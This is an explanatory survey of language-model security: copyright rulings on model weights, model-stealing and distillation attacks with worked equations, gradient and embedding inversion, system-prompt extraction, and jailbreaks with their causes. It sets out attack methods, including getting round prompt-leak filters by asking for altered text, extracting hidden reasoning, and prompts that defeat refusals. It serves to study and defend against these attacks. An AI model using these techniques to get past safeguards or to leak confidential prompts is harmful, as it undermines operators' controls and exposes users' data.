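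In the London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court ruled that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judge accepted that memorisation can happen but found no evidence that the model had memorised any of the copyrighted works in the case, and Getty had not claimed that it had. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty had also dropped its claim about copying during training because it couldn't show that the copying took place in the UK.

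The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Munich court had evidence that a model could reproduce particular works and the London court did not. The London court reasoned that weights can't be an infringing copy if they never contained a copy. That leaves open what would happen if a claimant proved memorisation.

The Munich court extended its approach to music in July 2026, when GEMA won most of its claims against the music generator Suno. Suno had argued that its weights contained only learned patterns. The court held that a work doesn't have to exist as a separate file, as long as technical means can make it perceptible from the weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Neither German judgment was final when Reed Smith published *gema notches a second transatlantic ai copyright win in germany*,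 and parts of the London ruling were also under appeal in July 2026.

US courts have mostly dealt with whether developers may train on copyrighted work, not with what the weights contain. In 2025, judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta found that training a language model on books could be fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying. The writers who sued hadn't shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that the first appeal decision, against the legal-research company ROSS, concerned a tool that didn't generate text and left the question of fair use open for models that do.

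How much a model has memorised of one book is a poor guide to how much it has memorised of another, as the results for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* show. Cooper and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult for authors to sue as a single group over memorisation. They also point out that developers of open-weight models could face greater liability than companies that only host their models, because if the weights count as a copy of a book, every download distributes another copy.

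## Copying a model through its outputs

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, but the model's answers still reveal something about them. An attacker may try to calculate the weights, which requires precise numerical outputs and has worked only on small models and on single layers of large ones. An attacker can also train another model to behave similarly, which requires only a large number of answers. American AI companies have accused Chinese competitors of copying their models this way on a huge scale.

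### Solving for a small model's parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied simple models by solving equations. One target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

An attacker who sees the probability p can reverse the last step, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals the total. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and a model with d weights and a constant takes d + 1 queries. For a model with two inputs, three queries are enough:

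- Inputs (0, 0) return 0.269, so the total is −1 and b = −1.
- Inputs (1, 0) return 0.731, so the total is 1 and w₁ = 2.
- Inputs (0, 1) return 0.182, so the total is −1.5 and w₂ = −0.5.

The attacker can now answer any further question without paying for it.

The researchers trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, then attacked them through the ordinary customer interface. Copying the two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and at most two and a half minutes each. The BigML models were decision trees, which have no equation to solve, so the attack used the reported confidence values to recognise which branch an input had followed. Copying these two models took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. With the confidence values hidden, the copies still matched on more than 99% of possible inputs,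 but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Yao and colleagues called such attacks on language models mostly theoretical in 2023, and they had good reason. Methods for copying larger neural networks change an input slightly and measure how the output changes, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models were also far larger than any network researchers had copied, and they contained components, such as attention, that the methods couldn't handle.

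### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided these problems by attacking only the last layer. By that point, the model has condensed the context into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

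The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. One Llama model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. It computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

The table shows an invented model with six tokens and a hidden size of two. The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (5, 5) |
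|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 5 |

Each logit for prompt C equals the matching logit for B plus twice the one for A. The logits for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of those for A and B, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden size is two. If the six logits could vary freely, new prompts would usually add new directions until there were six.

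The attacker can also use the logits to recover W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Columns A and B give token 1 the pair (1, 3), token 2 the pair (2, 1) and token 3 the pair (3, 4). The first two pairs add up to the third, just as the true rows of W do. More queries won't reveal the unknown matrix. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the logits unchanged.

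Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data varies in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop in that variation. For an open Pythia model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop became visible after slightly more than 2,048 queries. The estimate was within one of the true size for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

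Commercial services don't return every logit. At the time, OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The attack used the bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token. If the bias is 20 and a raised token's log-probability is 18 above the reference token's, its logit without the bias is 2 below the reference token's. Repeating this gives every logit relative to the reference, which is enough because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

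### Results on commercial models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. The costs in the last column for the last three models are estimates.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 |
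| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. After they corrected for the unknown matrix, the typical error in a weight was below 0.001. By comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

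A competitor can use the hidden size as a clue to a model's total size, but the layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama, it has 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the steps before the last one are not linear. Copying a whole language model this way therefore remains theoretical. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that researchers have also recovered a service's decoding algorithm, the procedure that picks each token from the probabilities.

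OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't say exactly what each company changed, but they compare several options. Refusing requests that use both a bias and log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias setting stops the attack, but some customers use that setting to control a model's output. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control. Hiding only the log-probabilities does not stop the attack, since an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token. The most efficient of these methods took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the main attack.

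A provider can also mislead the attacker by adding random dimensions to the last layer that are too weak to noticeably affect the answers. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions this way.

### Training a copy on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can have a different design and completely different weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

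As Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains, the term traditionally meant training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. For a language model, the loss at each position is then

loss = −sum over tokens of (teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))

In the earlier four-word example, the teacher's probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A student that gives each word 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. The loss is lowest, at 1.21, when the student matches the teacher exactly. At each position, the student receives the teacher's probabilities for all four words. A plain text answer gives only the one word the teacher sampled, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same probabilities.

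An outsider usually has access only to the teacher's text output. They collect or write prompts in the areas they care about, save the teacher's answers, remove the bad ones and fine-tune the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. The outsider can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

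### What transfers to the copy

Few published studies measure how much a language model gains from distilling a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than competitors had collected from its Claude models. The company also says that distilled models can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges contained little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled models. Anthropic gives no figures for these claims.

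The claims are plausible. Reasoning is useful in many fields, and a student won't learn to refuse if the distiller removes the refusals from its training data. But a student might pick up some caution from a cautious teacher's answers. Sokhansanj argues that nobody knows whether distillation substantially improves models that are already near the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones. He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test both this and whether safeguards transfer.

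A student model can also learn more than its training text appears to contain. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a student learned from lists of numbers to answer in German. The student and its teacher had started as the same model, though, so the result may not apply when a company distils a competitor's model.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

The public dispute began in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies under investigation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models. Computer Weekly's *US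 artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, which also describes Chinese companies reaching the models through third-party routing services.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its second report, in September, covered seven Chinese companies. Google also published a report on distillation attacks in 2026. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges.

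| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

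These counts don't measure how much the companies learned. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If these allegations are true, some of this traffic may never have become training data, and the practice exposed customers' private information to a company they hadn't chosen to use.

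In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

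The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The original R1 therefore can't have learned from GPT-5, though the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China has publicly rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the US uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February.

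Outsiders can do little to check the figures. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and reports from other providers, but it hasn't published the underlying records. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for tighter controls on chip exports. The agencies' advisory supports the claim that distillation took place, but doesn't establish how much the Chinese models gained from it. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence described the gains as "substantial", but Fox News reports that the company can't quantify them precisely.

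### Attack, breach of terms or ordinary practice

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes the dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Distillation between competitors also happens outside China. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Critics point out that the companies now complaining about distillation trained their own models on other people's work without permission.

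Anthropic doesn't object to distillation in itself. It defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, and says that stolen credit cards and login details usually make such campaigns possible.

Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word under US law. Distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and text written by an AI has no human author, so copyright gives the provider little protection. A trade-secret claim is difficult because anyone with an account can get similar answers. Distillation often violates a provider's terms of service, but an ordinary violation of terms generally isn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though using false identities to regain access after a ban might be.

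In July 2026, he wrote that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Two months later, Anthropic claimed that they could. If the claim is correct, it weakens this part of his case but doesn't affect his main recommendation, which is to act against fraudulent access instead of giving AI companies new rights over their models' outputs. Such rights could also restrict people who make open models from legitimately obtained answers.

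Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer exploited two interface settings that a provider could change, but distillation uses the answers the provider sells, so there is no flaw to repair. A provider can only make it harder to collect answers at scale or make the answers less useful for training.

### Query limits and account monitoring

Limits on each account would barely have slowed the campaigns in Anthropic's February report. The campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account over weeks or months, which many ordinary customers would exceed. Limits are more useful against the attack on the last layer, which needs many logits for the same prompt. But the provider still has to track queries across accounts, and the limit it chooses could reveal the hidden size.

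Providers can instead monitor for patterns across accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Other signs include shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. Another, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), is new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately.

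A provider can then ban the accounts or require proof of identity, but resellers make this less effective. One network managed over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved to another. Monitoring is weakest against purchased conversation logs, because real customers wrote the prompts for their own purposes and the distiller never contacts the provider.

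### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives distillers of some of the most valuable training material. Claude now returns a summary instead of its full reasoning, which also gives honest customers less to check. Distillers can still train on the final answers and code, and they have tried to recover the hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic, one company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract it. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since restricted how new accounts can edit a conversation around the hidden reasoning.

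Stronger restrictions may lead distillers to use other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of its Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A provider can shorten the reasoning, vary the style or send requests to a weaker model without telling the user. This could waste a distiller's money, but a customer wrongly identified as a distiller would also get worse answers without knowing why. Distillers can detect some changes by testing answer quality, and the agencies say Chinese companies already do this.

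### Output watermarks

A watermark can help prove copying but doesn't prevent it. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If 600 of 1,000 tokens come from that half, the count is 6.3 standard deviations above the expected 500, which would almost never happen by chance.

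A student model trained on watermarked text may inherit a weaker form of the watermark's preference for certain tokens. Suppose the student picks tokens from the favoured half of the vocabulary 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Over 1,000 tokens, the excess is only 0.6 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. Over 100,000 tokens, it is 6.3 standard deviations, so the provider could detect the preference by collecting enough of the student's output.

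Rewording the answers before training, or mixing them with other data, would weaken the watermark. Detecting it also wouldn't show how the student's developer got the text. People publish chatbot answers online, so a student model could pick up a faint watermark from ordinary web data even if its developer never queried the original model.

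## Recovering text from gradients, embeddings and hidden prompts

Software built on language models often turns text into long lists of numbers, then shares or stores them instead of the text. Someone who obtains the numbers can sometimes reconstruct the text, even word for word.

### Training together without sharing data

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose five hospitals want to fine-tune a model on patients' letters. A central server sends each hospital the current weights. Each hospital computes the gradient on its own letters and returns only the gradient. The server averages the gradients, updates the weights and sends them out again. In a common variant, each hospital trains for several steps before returning the changes to its weights.

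The letters never leave the hospitals, and people long believed that gradients were safe to share. Most attacks are designed for a server operator who follows the rules but tries to work out the letters from the gradients.

### An exact leak in one linear unit

A linear unit, a basic component of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant, the bias. Suppose the input is (2, −1, 3) and the error signal is 0.5, meaning that the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the output. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice as much, because the first input is 2, so the gradient for that weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Altogether:

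weight gradients = 0.5 × (2, −1, 3) = (1, −0.5, 1.5)

bias gradient = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Anyone who sees these four numbers can recover the input (2, −1, 3) by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. This fails only if the error signal is zero.

Summing the gradients from several inputs makes recovery harder. Suppose a second input is (0, 4, 1), with an error signal of −0.25. The summed weight gradients are (1, −1.5, 1.25) and the summed bias gradient is 0.25. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives (4, −6, 5), which matches neither input. But a real layer has many units, and each one mixes the same inputs in different proportions, which gives an attacker far more information about them.

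### Which tokens occurred

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table with one row per token. If a token doesn't occur in the text, changing its row doesn't affect the loss, so the row's gradient is exactly zero. The rows with non-zero gradients therefore show which tokens the text contains.

This works only if the model has a separate embedding table for its input. Many smaller models use the same table in the output layer, where softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so almost every row has a non-zero gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. With separate tables, they found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones. With GPT-2, which shares its table, they found 875 of 906, but only about a fifth of the tokens they picked out were right.

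A list of tokens can reveal a diagnosis or a surname but not the order of the tokens, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same list.

### Matching the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered whole sentences by trial and adjustment. The attacker starts with random embeddings and a random label, computes the gradient they would produce, and measures its distance from the real one:

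distance = ‖gradient of the guess − real gradient‖²

The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the distance, keeping the model's weights fixed. Finally, the attacker replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the table to get tokens. In three examples with the language model BERT, the attack turned random words into nearly correct copies of sentences from a conference website within 30 rounds.

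The method worked only on batches of up to eight examples, and text is harder to recover than images, just as adversarial examples are harder to create for text. *DAGER* (2024) reports that a later version of the method had a ROUGE-1 score of 73.3 out of 100 on single short sentences with GPT-2, but 8.9 on batches of eight. ROUGE-1 measures how many tokens the reconstruction and the original have in common.

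### Exact recovery from transformers

The DAGER attack tests candidate tokens instead of adjusting a guess, using the gradient of a weight matrix in the first attention layer. Each column of that gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors, just as the linear unit's weight gradients were a multiple of its input.

Take a model with vectors of three numbers and a text of two tokens, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). One column of the gradient might be

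0.5 × (1, 0, 1) − 0.2 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.5, −0.2, 0.3)

In every mixture of these two vectors, the third number is the sum of the first two. The attacker can work out this rule from the columns and check every token in the vocabulary against it. A token with the vector (1, 1, 0) breaks the rule, so it wasn't in the text. A token that wasn't in the text could pass only by an unlikely coincidence.

The attacker uses the second attention layer to find the order of the tokens. In a model that predicts the next token, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The attacker tries extending a partial sentence with each token that passed the first test, runs the first part of the model, and keeps the extensions that pass the same kind of test on the second layer's gradient. With 32 texts and GPT-2, the first test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000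 to fewer than 300, and adding the second test left exactly the 32 correct ones.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on film reviews for different batch sizes.

| Model | Hidden size | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The attack works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden size. In the small example, mixtures of three independent tokens could produce any list of three numbers, so every token in the vocabulary would pass the test. An attacker can therefore recover more text from one gradient of a larger model.

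Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Participants then share far fewer numbers, but this gives their text little protection. DAGER scored about 94–95 on Llama 2 with fairly large added matrices, and *MineGrad* (2026) reports near-perfect recovery from much smaller ones, though on the older models BERT and RoBERTa.

### Larger batches and attacks by other participants

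Newer attacks have made larger batches a weaker defence. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes the gradient of each, and looks for a small set whose gradients have a weighted sum matching the observed gradient. On batches of 16 long film reviews with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, its reconstructions scored 76.4 for overlap with the originals, compared with 31.6 for DAGER.

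The attacker can also be another participant, who never sees the others' individual gradients but receives the model before and after each update. They can therefore calculate the average gradient and subtract their own contribution. Shrikanth and colleagues search this remainder for a few sentences that fit it, subtract those sentences' gradients, and search again. In one test, four other participants each had 32 short sentences. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and later passes brought the total to 100 with no false ones. The batch had up to 2,048 tokens, well over the model's hidden size of 768.

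The comparison makes older attacks look worse than they are. DAGER recovered no sentences exactly, partly because it can't recover a sentence's last token in this kind of training, and one missing token counts as a failure. The new attack's recovery rate fell towards zero as the number of tokens grew further, and about a third of the texts it accepted were wrong when the length limit was 96 tokens. It works best on models with a particular layout, which GPT-2 doesn't have, and only 38 of the 57 sentences it accepted on GPT-2 were correct.

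### Adding noise to gradients

Participants can add random noise to their gradients before sharing them. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found that this protected images only when the noise greatly reduced the model's accuracy. An image classifier was 76.3% accurate without noise. Noise that lowered accuracy to 73.3% didn't stop the attack, and noise that did stop it lowered accuracy to 45.3%. Setting at least the smallest 20% of gradient values to zero worked better, but they tested this only against their own attack.

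DAGER is much more fragile, because a little noise pushes every vector off the exact rule. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a gradual one. It adjusts an embedding to bring the vectors it produces as close as possible to obeying the rules in 15 layers at once. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token texts on Google's Gemma 3 4B.

| Standard deviation of noise | DAGER, one text | TIGER, one text | TIGER, eight texts |
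|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

Fine-tuning with these amounts of noise barely affected Gemma's accuracy, which dropped only when the noise exceeded 0.01. An organisation that had tested its noise only against DAGER would have thought its data was safe. The last column shows that combining larger batches with noise protects better than either alone.

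Other recent attacks work less well when noise is added to the gradients. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered nothing at any noise level they tried, and Li and Li's attack scored only 9.6 on single texts with GPT-2 at a noise level of 0.0005. Noise levels aren't directly comparable across models, because the effect depends on how large the gradients are. None of these tests measures the protection from full differential privacy, which limits the size of each gradient as well as adding noise. Limiting gradient size alone made no difference to Shrikanth and colleagues' attack.

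Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the sum of all the gradients. This blocks attacks that need one participant's gradient, but it doesn't stop a participant who can reconstruct text from the average.

### Inverting stored embeddings

Many companies search their documents with embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a single vector, and the company stores the vectors in a database. A search turns the question into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it. The vectors look like meaningless numbers, so a company may guard them less carefully than the documents.

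An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each contains 24,576 bits, far more than the roughly 500 bits (32 × 15.6) needed to specify a 32-token passage from a vocabulary of 50,000. The passage may still be unrecoverable, because the embedding model could discard the exact wording and keep only the topic.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) showed that much of a passage's wording can be recovered from its embedding. Its method, Vec2Text, starts by guessing the passage and computing the guess's embedding. A trained model compares this with the stolen embedding and rewrites the guess to bring the two embeddings closer, and the process repeats. In one example, four rounds recovered the text perfectly. The method also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

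The attacker needs texts paired with their embeddings from the same embedding model, and these pairs are easy to make if the model is public or sold as a service. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed the need to train a separate attack model for each embedding model. Its method recovers the key meaning of a passage, which is enough to expose a diagnosis or a planned merger.

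A company should therefore protect stored embeddings as carefully as the documents they came from. If it deletes a customer's letter, for example, it should also delete the letter's embedding.

### Hidden states that identify their input

Language models also compute internal vectors, called hidden states, as they process a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same hidden state at the last token, and that this state therefore identifies the prompt uniquely.

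"Almost surely" means with probability 1. A simple function such as w² − 4w equals zero only at w = 0 and w = 4, so a value of w drawn at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of being either. The difference between two prompts' hidden states is a similarly smooth function of the model's weights, and weights drawn at random likewise have probability 0 of making it zero. Because there are finitely many possible prompts, this holds for all pairs at once.

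A prompt can be hard to find even if its hidden states identify it uniquely. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) assumes that the attacker has the last-layer vector at every position, which makes the search much easier because each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. An attacker with a copy of the model could try every token in the first position, keep the one that gives the right vector, and move on to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt would take at most 20 × 50,000 = 1 million trials, while testing whole prompts could take about 10^94. The proof of uniqueness also applies to exact numbers, and in practice rounding or added noise could make two similar prompts hard to tell apart.

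Ordinary chatbot users never see a model's hidden states. The risk is greater where a company stores them, or where one computer runs the model's early layers and sends the results to another. Token probabilities are easier to get than hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to these probabilities and cites several studies that trained programs to recover prompts from them.

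### Disclosure of system prompts

A model can write out its own system prompt, so an attacker who wants a product's prompt usually doesn't need any of this mathematics. The system prompt is in the same context as the user's text, and instruction tuning teaches models to quote, summarise and translate any text in it. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is also part of that text, and the model may not follow it.

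Models can also reveal their instructions without an attack. *PromptKeeper* (2024) notes that an ordinary question about what an assistant can do may lead it to reveal its role and restrictions. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) found that leakage depends on the prompt's length, the type of text and the size of the model, and that models more often reveal prompts whose text is predictable to them.

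Researchers score these attacks by comparing the model's answer with the real system prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) counts approximate matches as successes, since a copy with one wrong comma is just as useful to the attacker. A real attacker has no original to compare with, and the model may have invented a plausible prompt. The text is more likely to be genuine if several differently worded requests produce it.

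The same study tested a filter that blocks any answer sharing a five-word sequence with the system prompt. The filter cut the success rate of a simple attack to 0% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but an attacker can get around it by asking for the prompt in an altered form and then reversing the change. Larger models were more vulnerable to this, probably because they are better at following such requests. On the small model Alpaca-7B, the filter stopped almost every attempt.

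Screening questions has a similar weakness. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that gives each question a risk score. It catches crude attempts to extract the system prompt but is less effective when an attacker spreads the attempt over several messages and adapts to the replies.

Operators should therefore write system prompts as if users will read them. A leaked instruction about tone does little harm, but a leaked password could give an attacker access to a database. The operator can instead keep the password in ordinary software that contacts the database for the model and checks what each user may see. The model then receives only the results, so no prompt can make it reveal the password.

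## Jailbreaks and the limits of safety training

Developers can't easily keep harmful knowledge out of a model's weights the way an operator can keep a password out of its context. Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests for that knowledge, and jailbreaks get past those refusals.

### Two causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusals fail. The first is that a model's training objectives compete. Developers train one network to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an unlikely continuation. Training also discouraged both, so the model may comply.

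In one test, GPT-4 answered 25% of 32 harmful requests when the prompts included instructions that conflicted with refusing. It answered none when the researchers reversed those instructions, so the extra text alone didn't cause the failures. The conflict is also part of the training method. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, on which it based GPT-4, with reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour.

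The second cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining. A model learns many languages, formats and styles from the web, but its developers write refusal examples for only some of them. It may therefore understand and answer a harmful request in a form that safety training missed. More capable models can be more vulnerable. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in one unusual format and gave harmful answers to 3% of them, while the more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%.

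No simple attack in the study worked on more than half of the requests, but for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Training against known attacks helped only partly. Claude resisted every attack of one popular type and even refused a harmless request presented in the same way, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to resist that type, but it remained vulnerable to others.

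Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' training, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this explanation a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood".

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model started 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal to the base model, which had no safety training, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. People who start by refusing rarely go on to comply,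 so a model trained on ordinary text tends to continue the refusal.

To find out where safety training had changed the model, the researchers took a fixed harmful answer and went through it token by token. At each position, they gave the base model and the tuned model the same request and the same preceding tokens, then compared their probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

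divergence = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability under the tuned model and q its probability under the base model. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first begins a refusal. At the start of the answer, the base model gives it a probability of 0.05 and the tuned model 0.95:

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65

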